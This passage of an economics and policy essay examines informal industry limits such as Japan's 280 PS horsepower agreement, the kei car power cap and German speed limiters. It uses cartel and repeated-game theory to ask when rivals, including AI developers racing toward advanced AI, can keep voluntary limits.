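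The ratings makers published abroad are more reliable evidence. Mitsubishi rated its GTO sports car at 276 bhp in Japan and 320 bhp in America, where it was sold as the 3000GT VR-4. The two versions had the same rated maximum torque and, according to Car Throttle, no mechanical differences. *Japan's 276hp rule* (davo-cls, 2001), a June post on an Acura forum, pointed out that Nissan's new Infiniti Q45 saloon had 340 hp in America but only 276 in Nissan's Japanese advertising.

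| Car | Rated in Japan | Higher figure | Basis for the higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Skyline GT-R (R32) | 280 PS | About 304 PS | Car Throttle's estimate, no test named |
| Nissan Skyline GT-R (R34) | 280 PS | Over 355 PS | Car Throttle's estimate, no test named |
| Mitsubishi GTO | 280 PS | 324 PS | American rating, reported by Car Throttle |
| Nissan Cima (Infiniti Q45) | 280 PS | 345 PS | American rating, reported on a forum |

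Some of the gap could come from differences in how makers tested their engines. *Missing horses*, a press article, explains that American test rules once let companies choose the fuel, adjust the engine's electronics and leave out accessories such as power steering. When SAE, the engineering body that writes the standard, tightened the rules, Toyota cut the rating of the Lexus LS 430 from 290 to 283 hp (2%) and that of the RX 330 from 230 to 223 hp (3%). The GTO's American rating was 16% higher than its Japanese one and the Q45's was 23% higher, so lax testing probably explains only a small part of the gap.

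The cars sold in Japan could also have actually been less powerful. Car Throttle treats the GTO's identical torque as proof that the engines were the same, but a maker could use software alone to reduce turbo pressure only at high revs, which would lower maximum power without changing maximum torque. The Sankei report, as go go go summarises it, also mentions the inefficiency of building cars to two standards. There would have been little reason to complain about that if makers had only printed a lower number in the Japanese catalogue. Most likely some makers understated their engines' power and others detuned them.

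A few cars exceeded the limit openly. Nissan's racing division, Nismo, built the 400R, a reworked GT-R with 400 PS. Subaru also sold limited editions above the limit, including the Impreza S201 at 300 hp, the Impreza S202 at 320 and the Legacy S401 at 293, according to go go go. Car Throttle says the limit exempted cars from makers' in-house tuning arms, but it cites no such rule. Rivals may have ignored cars that sold in small numbers, as the kei makers later ignored the Caterham.

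Carmakers that understated an engine's power still got some of the benefit of the extra power, because enthusiasts knew which cars were faster than their ratings. But the makers could not advertise the real figure, and ordinary buyers could not easily learn it. The limit therefore restrained marketing more than engineering. Any limit on what companies declare carries this risk, including one on the capabilities of AI models.

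### Why makers wanted to end it

The limit never applied to imported cars. According to the Sankei summary, by 2004 Porsche and AMG, the performance division of Mercedes-Benz, were selling cars with 400 hp in Japan. Japanese makers could build cars that were just as fast, but they could not advertise them that way.

Imports had been exempt from the start, so they don't by themselves explain why the limit ended when it did. The bigger change was that 300 hp had become ordinary. Writing about the V6 in the US version of the Honda Legend, the American trade magazine WardsAuto said that a 300 hp six-cylinder engine without a turbocharger would have astonished the industry ten years earlier. Such engines had since become common. In 1989 the limit had affected a few sports cars, but by 2004 it also affected large, comfortable saloons that competed with BMW and Mercedes-Benz.

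Export models made the problem worse. Makers had to offer competitive power in America and Europe, then either detune the same car for Japan or falsely claim they had. Sankei also reported a view that the limit was holding back development in general. Foreign companies designed chassis, brakes and suspension for high power, while Japanese companies designed them around 280 PS. One member replied to go go go that the limit had done some good here by pushing makers to compete on handling and four-wheel drive instead.

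According to a GlobeCLK post, the limit was supposed to last three years, but makers kept it when the Japanese economy weakened in the early 1990s because it saved them the cost of competing on power. Buyers were also turning to minivans, sport utility vehicles and kei cars, none of which came near 280 PS. The post gives no source for the three-year plan. The rest is plausible, since a company short of money has good reason to favor an agreement that spares it expensive competition.

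Meanwhile, the safety case for the limit had weakened. The News Wheel says that road deaths began to fall in the mid to late 1990s, as airbags, antilock brakes and better seat belts spread. An article from the Japan Economic Foundation cites a government white paper that counted 5,744 deaths in 2007, 40% fewer than ten years before, which implies about 9,600 in 1997. So in 1997, after eight years of the limit, deaths were only a little lower than in 1988, and they fell much faster afterwards. They kept falling after the limit ended, to 2,839 in 2020, though the pandemic kept many people off the roads that year.

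These totals are a poor test of whether the limit saved lives, because cars with close to 280 PS were a small part of Japan's traffic and a change in how often they crashed would hardly affect the national figures. But JAMA could not use the totals to defend the limit either.

### Did Honda break the limit?

Many retellings describe the end as a breach by Honda. Engineering Community's *15 Years at 276 HP*, for example, says that Honda "publicly broke" the agreement in 2004. The reports from that year suggest something more orderly:

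- **10 June.** This is the date on go go go's summary of the Sankei report, which said that JAMA had decided to end the limit. In the same thread, go go go added that the next Honda Legend, with 300 hp, was expected to be the first car above it.
- **July.** JAMA's chairman, Itaru Koeda, told the press that the association had found no relationship between speed and road deaths, and called for an end to the limit.
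- **8 August.** GlobeCLK reported that the limit was gone and that Honda's next Legend would have 300 PS.
- **7 October.** Honda put the Legend on sale in Japan. In its release, Honda (2004) gave the output as 221 kW (300 PS) at 6,200 revolutions per minute.

The News Wheel, the source for Koeda's July statement, calls him JAMA's former chairman, but he still held the post. As chairman, he signed both *JAMA Welcomes the Interim Report of the Japanese Government’s Energy Conservation Subcommittee* on 17 June 2004 and *JAMA Welcomes the New National Leadership Lineup* on 27 September. He was therefore speaking for the industry, not just giving a retired official's opinion. It is unclear why he was still calling for an end to the limit in July if JAMA had decided to end it in June. Perhaps the members had agreed in principle and the public announcement came later, or one of the summaries has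 the date wrong.

By either date, JAMA had abandoned the limit well before the Legend went on sale. People at the time often said both that JAMA had ended the agreement and that Honda had broken it, as one participant did in an October forum thread, *Interesting stuff JDM Legend press release* (2004). A reply in a December thread, *HP wars in Japan! ... 286HP ban lifted* (Logic717, 2004), put it better, saying the companies had "agreed to forget the agreement".

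Honda might still have forced the decision. It must have started work on the Legend years before June 2004, and it could have told JAMA that it would publish the car's real power figure whatever the others did. The other makers might then have preferred to end the limit together rather than have one member break it. Car Throttle says every maker knew the others would follow as soon as one exceeded 280 PS on paper, which would have made such a threat effective.

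However, there is no direct evidence of a threat. The engine isn't evidence of one, because Honda needed 300 hp for the American market and could have printed 280 PS in the Japanese catalogue, as Nissan had done with the Q45. The Legend was also an unlikely car to start a dispute over. According to Honda's release, the previous model weighed 7.86 kg per PS. A 280 PS car with that ratio would weigh 2.2 tonnes, so the old Legend must have been well below the limit. Honda priced the new one at 5.25 million yen and aimed to sell 500 a month in Japan.

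The Legend also caused Honda no apparent trouble. None of the accounts mentions a complaint from a rival maker. In November, Honda announced that the car had won Japan's Car of the Year award, though the award does not show what rival makers thought.

The industry had also ended a similar limit in an orderly way before. Makers voluntarily kept motorcycles sold in Japan to 750 cc until 1988, when they abolished the cap, according to *Chapter II*, part of Honda's own company history. That year Honda began importing its American-built Gold Wing, which exceeded the old cap. By August 2004 the industry was also working on lifting a 100 PS limit on motorcycles, according to GlobeCLK.

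On this evidence, the makers agreed to end the 280 PS limit, and Honda was the first to openly exceed it. Years of secret breaches probably made agreement easier, because the limit was no longer restraining makers much. Garage Dreams' *Why Are Japanese Cars Limited To 276hp?* says the makers were admitting what everyone had known for a while. Honda then published nearly the same power figure for the Legend in Japan and America.

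The horsepower war came more slowly than forum members expected in December 2004. Car Throttle lists a 284 bhp Mitsubishi Lancer Evolution and a Lexus hybrid with similar power among the cars that followed the Legend. The clear break came in 2007, when Nissan released a new GT-R with 473 bhp (480 PS).

### Why one limit ended and the other did not

Kei makers kept to 64 PS throughout, although Koeda's argument applied to them too. If JAMA had found no link between speed and deaths, it had no more reason to limit the power of kei cars than of sports cars. Safety therefore probably didn't keep the kei limit in place. Kei makers, unlike makers of larger cars, had a tax privilege to protect.

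Exports also made a difference, because makers sold their larger cars around the world and anyone could see that the Japanese and American power ratings differed. Few kei cars are exported, so there is rarely a foreign rating to compare with the Japanese one.

| | 280 PS limit | Kei limit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To reduce road deaths and avoid a power race | Probably to avoid a power race and protect the tax privilege |
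| Parties | Japanese makers of larger cars, through JAMA | A handful of Japanese kei makers, later joined in practice by BYD |
| Gain from breaking it | Small at first, then larger as 300 hp became normal for luxury cars | Small for most models, larger for sports models |
| Ease of checking | Easy for rated power; foreign ratings cast doubt on real power | Easy for rated power; real power needs a test |
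| Outside competition | Strong, from imported cars that were exempt | Almost none before BYD, apart from about 100 Caterhams a year |
| Outcome | JAMA ended it in 2004 after years of understated ratings | Still in place in 2026 among mass-market makers |

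## When can rivals keep a limit that no law enforces?

Economists know the problem behind both power limits mainly from cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. Although a cartel harms its customers and a power limit may protect people, each firm in either kind of agreement would gain by breaking it while the others kept it, and none could sue a rival for doing so.

### From one decision to many

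Suppose two carmakers each decide whether to keep a power limit for the coming year. The profits below are invented, and each pair lists the first maker's profit first.

| | Second maker keeps the limit | Second maker breaches |
|---|---|---|
| First maker keeps the limit | 10, 10 | 2, 16 |
| First maker breaches | 16, 2 | 6, 6 |

A maker earns more by breaching the limit, whatever its rival does. It earns 16 instead of 10 if the rival keeps the limit, and 6 instead of 2 if the rival breaches too. So both breach and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept the limit. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

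Real carmakers face each other again the next year, so each can base its behaviour on what the other did before. The simplest such strategy is a grim trigger, in which a carmaker keeps the limit as long as everyone has kept it and abandons it permanently after any breach.

Let R be what each maker earns under mutual restraint (10), T what it earns by breaching alone (16), and P what it earns after restraint has collapsed (6). The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a maker gives to the next period's profit against this period's. Permanent restraint is then worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R / (1 − δ). A breach brings T once and P in every later period. Restraint is worth at least as much as a breach if

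R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these profits the discount factor must be at least 6/10, or 0.6. At exactly 0.6, restraint and breach are both worth 25. At 0.9, restraint is worth 100 and a breach only 70.

The makers don't need to like each other or even talk for this to work. The threat is credible because a maker whose rival has breached the limit earns 6 by breaching it too and only 2 by keeping it alone.

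A period is the time rivals take to notice a breach and respond. A company that discounts future profit by 10% a year would still have a discount factor of 0.62 if its rivals needed five years to respond. Ordinary business impatience therefore poses little threat to a limit. Slow detection and a contest that might soon end are bigger threats.

If rivals take k periods to notice a breach, the breacher collects T in each of them, and restraint holds only if δ to the power k is at least 0.6. With k = 4, δ must be at least about 0.88. If each period also carries a chance q that the contest ends for good, future profits count for less, and δ × (1 − q) replaces δ. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which restraint holds.

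| Periods before rivals see a breach | Contest never ends | 10% chance of ending each period | 20% chance of ending each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.98 | Impossible |
| 8 | 0.94 | Impossible | Impossible |

A patient company can manage either problem alone, but together they quickly rule out restraint. Restraint also fails from the start if both sides know exactly when the contest will end. Nobody has a reason to hold back in the last period, so nobody has anything to lose by breaching the limit in the period before it, and so on back to the beginning.

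The table also assumes that the contest ends by chance. If it ends because a breacher wins, T should include the prize. Raising T from 16 to 40 raises the required discount factor from 0.6 to 0.88, even with immediate detection.

A shared privilege has the opposite effect. Suppose a tax break is worth V to each maker, and a breach would lead the government to withdraw it with probability r. A maker that breaches then loses rV on average. If rV exceeds the gain, T − R, even a single breach leaves the maker worse off on average, whether or not rivals retaliate. With V = 80 and r = 0.1, the expected loss is 8 and the gain is 6. The privilege protects the limit much less once one maker has breached it, because the tax break is already at risk and a second breach may add little to that risk.

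### Why one number and not another

The same calculation could support a limit of 60 PS, 64 PS or 70 PS, so it doesn't explain how makers come to expect the same one. The economist Thomas Schelling offered an explanation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they hadn't arranged a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither answer was better than many others, but both stood out, and people expected the other person to notice that too. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

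His reasoning also explains why some limits are easier to keep than others. Armies in the Second World War mostly refrained from using poison gas against each other. Enemies can share the rule "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have left each side guessing how much, where and against whom. An army that went slightly past the rule could not have counted on its enemy to stop at the same new point.

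The output of the most powerful kei car on sale was a natural focal point because anyone could look it up and it needed no interpretation. A limit without an agreed unit of measurement is harder to keep, because each party can honestly believe that it is complying while its rivals think it isn't.

### Telling a breach from bad luck

Rivals need to know the limit and be able to see whether others keep it. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, made detecting cheating the central problem of cartels. In his account, firms would profit from colluding, but any member that can secretly cut its price earns more than by keeping to the agreement. Members therefore have to detect secret cuts so that they can match the lower price, which removes the cheater's advantage.

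A breach is easier to detect when more people know about it. If a rival has an independent chance p of hearing about each price cut, its chance of hearing about at least one of n cuts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, a seller who makes 100 secret cuts has a 63% chance of being discovered, and one who makes 1,000 is almost certain to be. Stigler concluded that firms would keep to the agreed price with many small buyers even while they cheated with a few large ones.

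He also expected collusion to work best against governments that buy through sealed bids, because officials open the bids in public and every firm sees what the others offered. Rivals can see a kei car's rated power as easily as an opened bid, but its real power, more like a private discount, is harder to see.

When prices are hidden, a firm must infer cheating from the customers it loses, but it always loses some by chance. Stigler calculated how much business a cheater could take from a rival before the rival became suspicious. With two sellers and customers who return 80% of the time, the cheater could gain 12.6% in sales if there were 20 buyers but only 5.7% if there were 100, because chance is easier to rule out with more buyers. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player would expect to lose 15 rounds out of 50. A player who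 loses 20 may just be unlucky, but one who loses 400 out of 1,000 should suspect the die.

Stigler adds that a group that is bad at detecting cheating can still survive if it asks little of its members. If it sets prices only slightly above the competitive level, they gain little by cheating. He also warns that the historical record is biased, since conspiracies that hold together are less likely to come to light. Any list of informal limits could be biased in both directions, because people may overlook quiet successes and may never hear of proposals that failed before anyone adopted them.

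*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to limit output but cannot be sure whether a rival has cheated. Each firm knows only its own output and the market price. A low price could mean that a rival overproduced or that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed number of periods and then limit output again.

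No firm in the model ever cheats, and every firm can work that out, yet the punishments still happen whenever demand is low enough. The firms have to punish low prices anyway, because overproducing would otherwise become safe. They also do best to accept somewhat smaller profits from collusion so that punishments are rarer. A price war is therefore poor evidence that a cartel has failed, since it may help keep the cartel together.

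Green and Porter assume a stable industry, identical products and no way to punish one firm without punishing all. They also think firms would need an explicit agreement to coordinate on rules this complicated. Laboratory evidence supports this view. *Collusion with secret price cuts* reports experiments in which players colluded less when they couldn't see each other's behaviour clearly, as the theory predicts, but mostly drifted into ordinary competition instead of using trigger strategies. A tacit understanding probably needs clear evidence of breaches more than the theory suggests, because people who haven't agreed on a procedure for doubtful cases may not invent one.

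### When temptation grows

A limit won't hold if the gain from breaking it becomes too large, even if rivals can see every breach. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) argues that cartels are weakest when business is good. A firm that undercuts its rivals in a boom takes an unusually large market at once, while the punishment comes later, when demand is likely to have returned to normal.

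Suppose demand in the carmakers' example doubles for one year, so that R is 20 and T is 32, and then returns to normal. The gain from a breach rises from 6 to 12, but the later loss stays the same, so the required discount factor rises from 0.6 to 0.75. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms respond by colluding less ambitiously in booms, which keeps the temptation small enough to resist. As evidence, Rotemberg and Saloner cite price wars among American railways in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, both in periods of high demand, and cement prices that tended to fall when the economy grew.

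They assume that each period's demand is independent of the last. If rivals expect growth to continue, the future profits they would lose by breaching the limit also grow, and restraint may even become easier. Fast growth mainly threatens a limit when each party thinks the present opportunity won't come again.

A limit is also harder to keep when there are more firms. In Rotemberg and Saloner's basic case, the products are identical, so a firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market. With N equal firms, a firm that breaks the limit multiplies its profit for one period by N. If demand is steady, restraint requires δ to be at least 1 − 1/N, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. Few products are so alike that a small advantage wins every customer, but a market in which the best product wins most of the business comes close to this case.

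### Limits that communities police themselves

Cartel theory relies on crude penalties, usually a return to full competition for everyone. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many communities do better. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied people who shared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation water. Each user gains by taking more, but all lose if the resource collapses. Some communities had still kept their own limits for centuries.

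At Alanya in Turkey, fishers listed the good fishing spots and drew lots for them at the start of the season. Each boat then moved to the next spot every day, so everybody had a turn at the best ones. A fisher who went to the wrong spot would meet the person whose turn it was, who had good reason to object. Checking that people followed the rule took almost no extra effort, because those who benefited from it were already there.

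Penalties in long-lived commons usually started small and grew with repeated or serious offences. In some Japanese villages, guards patrolled the shared mountain land and collected modest fines, sometimes in sake. A mild first penalty shows the offender that others are watching and everyone else that they aren't fools for complying. It also allows for mistakes, whereas under a grim trigger, in which one breach ends cooperation for good, a single misunderstanding would destroy the limit.

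The communities Ostrom studied also decided who could use the resource, let users take part in changing the rules, and had cheap ways to settle disputes. Governments at least allowed them to organise. Her cases are weaker evidence about companies, because most of the communities were local and their members depended on the resource, knew each other and expected their children to live there. A newcomer with a better boat usually couldn't start a rival fishery elsewhere.

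### Racing to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applies the same tools to AI. In its model, the best known of the early ones, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If it chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

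Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity usually make the race more dangerous, and, surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A leader that knows its exact lead will take just enough risk to stay ahead. If enmity is 1 and its lead is 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can't adjust its risk this way.

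The result has exceptions even within the model. Full public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, and enmity and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 67% with full public knowledge and 78% if each team knows only its own capability.

A later model, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, changes the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. Rivals then cut corners when they learn that they are close and relax when they learn that they are far apart. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads are highly decisive. *Information in risky technology races*, a post about this line of research, suggests that openness is probably helpful in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, and cautions against relying too heavily on any one model.

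The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so they can use what they learn about a rival to decide how much risk to take, but not to reward restraint or respond to a breach. In a repeated game, restraint depends on knowing what rivals are doing. The finding is therefore a good reason to worry about publishing who is ahead in a close race that will soon end, but a weak argument against verification (any way for one party to check that another keeps a limit) in a contest that will last for years.

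#### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats safety as a collective problem for AI companies. It lists five conditions that make them more likely to cooperate: they expect others to cooperate, gain a lot if everyone does, lose little if they cooperate alone, gain little by exploiting others' cooperation, and lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

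Whether a maker should expect to earn more by keeping the limit or breaching it can depend on p, the probability that its rival keeps it. With the carmakers' original profits, breaching is better at any p. But if any breach also puts the tax privilege at risk, at an expected cost of 8 to each maker, the choice changes. If the rival keeps the limit, a maker now earns 10 by keeping it and 8 by breaching. If the rival breaches, the maker loses 6 by keeping the limit and 2 by breaching. Keeping the limit is therefore better if p is above two thirds. This changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each maker does best by doing what the other does. The main obstacle to keeping the limit is then doubt about whether the other maker will keep it.

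Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they treat companies as caring only about profit, which they regard as a pessimistic simplification. They also assume that companies can tell cooperation from defection, but admit that real agreements may be too vague for that. They expect repeated interaction to help, but note that very rapid AI progress could make the contest more like a game played only once. They are writing about investment in safety, and they say companies could cooperate on it while still competing on research. Companies would give up more under a limit on frontier capability, because capability is what they compete on.

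*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Those who favour racing think it is the best choice whatever a rival does. The paper argues that they overestimate the prize, underestimate the dangers of haste and forget that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If that is right, the payoff from racing alone is lower than they think, and may be lower than that from mutual restraint. The disagreement is largely about facts, above all how dangerous the technology is and how much the winner gets.

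*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this trade-off for two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each can pause or race, and racing sacrifices some safety for a better chance of winning. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so W measures how much winning matters. If the two are equal, racing has a safety level of 0.85, and the model's measure of technological uncertainty is 0.15, a country that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73%. If its win would then carry a 15% chance of a disaster worth 0 to everyone, racing alone is worthwhile only if W is above about 0.47. Selfish countries could therefore agree to pause if they believed the loser would still do fairly well.

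#### Models in which firms can respond

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models in 2026 that let firms react to each other over time. In both models, each of two firms earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, and both firms know how large the risk is.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops can't start again, and that the risk comes only from pushing the technology further. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. A firm can stop first at that point because it knows its rival will see it stop and no longer want to continue. If detection is slow, the firms may never stop, in which case disaster is certain.

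How quickly firms must learn that a rival has stopped depends on how dangerous the race is. In one of the paper's examples, with time measured in years and profits discounted at about 10% a year, endless racing becomes possible only if a firm needs more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. This threshold is so lenient because the example has a 63% chance of disaster in the first year of racing, and few firms would need much persuading to stop at that level of risk.

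In the model, faster detection can do harm if a rival might be irrational and never stop, because it tempts each firm to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. In one example, with only about an 8% chance that the rival is rational, the two can agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. Somewhat faster news makes that impossible, and stopping becomes viable again only when news takes less than about seven months. A small increase in transparency may therefore be worse than no increase, even though a large one helps.

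*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can slow down, pause and resume. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed rate. Going beyond it exposes both firms to disaster, and they stay exposed during a pause until the threshold catches up. Fudenberg and Koh call keeping to the threshold "pacing".

If the danger is low, each firm does better by racing, and two firms that start out equal can't sustain restraint. If the danger is high, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, so racing can't continue forever. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, and the firms' expectations decide which one happens. In one example from this middle range, two equal firms that slow down together do about 16% better than two that race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival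 keeps racing does about 1.5% worse than if it had raced too. Neither firm therefore wants to slow down if it expects the other to keep racing, even though both would gain from restraint.

Hidden progress makes a limit harder to keep. A firm that can develop a model internally for some time before rivals see it can build a lead that punishment won't remove. In the middle range, firms can still sustain pacing if this delay is short enough. If the danger is high enough, they can sustain it however long the delay is.

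These models are the closest match to a limit on frontier capability, because the firms choose how fast to advance as well as how careful to be. Their weakest assumption is probably that both firms know the danger and agree on it. A company that thinks disaster is unlikely would see a race worth winning where its rival sees a shared threat. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. That suggests a stag hunt between those two, but such promises are easy to make, and these came from only two of the competitors.

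The number of competitors could matter for another reason. In a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). That paper divides the incentive to race into impatience, indifference to the risk that a firm imposes on others, and the contest for position. An agreement among rivals could reduce the last two, but it wouldn't make the firms more patient.

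#### How people play

Experiments give some idea of whether people behave like the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. The unsafe choice immediately brought faster progress and more money, but it added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' choices depended on their early moves, their opponent's behaviour and their fear of falling behind, as well as on how much risk they liked to take.

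*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game for language models. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps per round instead of 1, and after the fifth round the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The frontier models followed more extreme policies than people, whose choices varied more.

In the game for language models, only the reckless player lost its winnings after a failure, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The participants in the human experiment were also not company directors who answer to investors. But they responded to their opponent's choices, which fits the repeated-game account. People may hold back while others do, and a single visible breach can quickly lead to more.

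### Seven conditions

The theory and Ostrom's cases suggest seven conditions that help rivals keep a limit without a law. A limit can survive without some of them, because strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, a limit can survive slower detection of violations if the companies are patient, and the prospect of a large shared loss can deter violations in place of retaliation by rivals.

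1. **A breach gains little.** T should not be far above R. A limit near the level that competitors have already reached, as the kei limit was, is easier to accept than one that requires them to give up something valuable. The gain can grow later, so a limit that was once easy to keep may become hard.

2. **Rivals detect a breach fast.** They need to see it before the breacher has built a lead that they can't undo. The evidence should also be clear enough that they don't mistake bad luck or an honest success for cheating.

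3. **A breach brings a credible penalty or a shared loss.** A penalty is credible if the others would want to carry it out when the time came. A shared loss needs no retaliation, but each party must believe that its own breach could cause the loss.

4. **The parties are few and lasting.** Each then has more to lose from a collapse and expects to face the same rivals for years. New entrants weaken a limit unless they also have reasons to keep it.

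5. **There is an obvious number.** Everyone can find it without bargaining and knows when somebody has passed it.

6. **The parties can compete in other ways.** This raises R, because a company with a better product can still profit from it. It would undermine a price cartel, whose members would spend their extra profits on winning customers by other means. It does no such harm to a limit on power, as long as the other forms of competition don't recreate the danger that the limit was meant to prevent.

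7. **An authority stands in the background.** It can threaten a stricter rule or withdraw a privilege if self-restraint fails, and it can keep outsiders from exploiting those who hold back. It must also tolerate the understanding, since a government that punishes rivals for coordinating can end a limit that all of them want to keep.

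## How have informal limits fared in other industries?

The kei limit meets most of these seven conditions, but a single case that lasted can't show which of them mattered. Carmakers, motorcycle makers, distillers and biologists have also kept limits that no law required, with very different results.

### The 250 km/h limit on German cars

In 1987 BMW launched the 750i, a luxury saloon with a 300 PS twelve-cylinder engine, and limited its top speed to 250 km/h, though it could have reached about 270 km/h. In a history of the model, BMW (2012) writes that it set this limit by arrangement with other carmakers and because of the tyres available in 1986. No kei maker's account of the 64 PS limit is nearly as direct.

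BMW limited its cars to 250 kph to discourage German politicians from imposing a general speed limit on the autobahn, according to European Rubber Journal's *Carmakers are dropping 250kph speed limiters*, a trade report from about 2005. Mercedes-Benz, Audi and others adopted the same limit, but Porsche didn't.

It is hard to tell how serious the threat was. The government had tested a 100 km/h limit on stretches of autobahn in 1984 and 1985 to measure its effect on exhaust emissions, and it saw no reason in the results for a general limit. It ruled one out in its answer to a question from the Greens, Deutscher Bundestag's *Allgemeines Tempolimit* (1991). But the following April, Los Angeles Times' *A Brake on Speed Demons* (1992) reported that a limit seemed inevitable. In a poll of 1,043 drivers for the magazine *Stern*, 65% favoured a limit of about 130 km/h, and 56% said they would buy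 a slower car if a limit were introduced.

The voluntary limit was a small burden on them by comparison. It was nearly twice the recommended autobahn speed of 130 km/h, so few drivers would have noticed it and it can't have made the roads much safer.

Porsche's absence from the agreement became a problem as ordinary sports cars grew faster. By about 2005, a six-cylinder Porsche Boxster with 239 hp could reach 256 km/h and overtake much more powerful and expensive cars from the companies that kept the limit. One German executive told the trade press this was "ridiculous". The fastest models sold in small numbers but earned high margins.

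The makers gradually loosened the limit. Audi sold a few RS6 Plus cars with a 280 km/h limiter as a test, without any public discussion. Mercedes let buyers of its AMG models ask for 280 or 300 km/h. BMW was preparing something similar for its M cars, and a board member stressed that the M division was a separate company. Lexus wanted to drop the limit too, but an executive said it was waiting for Audi to go first. By then, according to an industry analyst, the limit had been ineffective for years because many owners replaced their cars' engine chips.

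Many fast German cars are now limited to 250 km/h as standard, and their makers earn money by charging customers to raise the limit. BMW (2024) limits its M5 to 250 km/h, or 305 km/h with an optional package, and New Atlas describes a similar option on the Mercedes SL 55 AMG. In South Africa, BMW's package cost 25,000 to 35,000 rand when bought on its own (Makwana, *BMW M Driver's Package now available in South Africa*). No public road there has a speed limit above 120 km/h, so buyers could legally use the extra speed only on a track.

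Germany never introduced the general speed limit that the makers feared. In Deutscher Bundestag's *Zum Tempolimit auf deutschen Autobahnen für besseren Klimaschutz und mehr Verkehrssicherheit* (2007), the government again saw no need for one, although 55% of Germans in one poll wanted a limit and carmakers had begun to make exceptions to their voluntary one. About 30% of the autobahn network has permanent or temporary limits, according to *Autobahn-Tempolimit* (2025), a position paper from ADAC, the German motoring club. The carmakers' association still lobbies against a general limit. The voluntary limit perhaps helped to prevent a law in the late 1980s, but nobody punished carmakers for breaking it.

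### The 300 km/h limit on motorcycles

During the 1990s the leading motorcycle makers competed to sell the world's fastest production bike. Honda's Super Blackbird was the fastest, at 176 mph (283 km/h), until Suzuki released the Hayabusa in 1999. Motorcycle News' *Eyewitness 1999* gives the Hayabusa a genuine top speed of 194 mph (312 km/h).

European and Japanese makers agreed to limit their motorcycles to 300 km/h from 2000, amid rumours of new laws and import bans, according to the National Motor Museum's *Suzuki GSX1300R Hayabusa*. The number may have come from the people who wanted a law, as Jalopnik's *The History Of The Gentlemen's Agreement That Capped Motorcycle Speed* describes a movement in Europe to limit motorcycles to 300 km/h. It adds that Kawasaki's American branch told *Cycle World* that the new ZX-12R could go faster, but that the company had limited it because of these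 proposals.

Kawasaki's explanation doesn't require an agreement, since each maker could have read about the same proposal and stopped at the same speed on its own. The story of a joint agreement comes from journalists and a museum, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the German limit, which BMW itself confirms.

The makers gave up very little. Going from 312 to 300 km/h reduced the fastest bike's top speed by about 4%, and they could still compete on power and acceleration. The Hayabusa had 175 bhp in 1999. The 2008 model had 194 hp, one more than Kawasaki's ZX-14, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki Hayabusa is about speed, and then some*. The reviewer wrote that the title of fastest production motorcycle had more or less lost its meaning.

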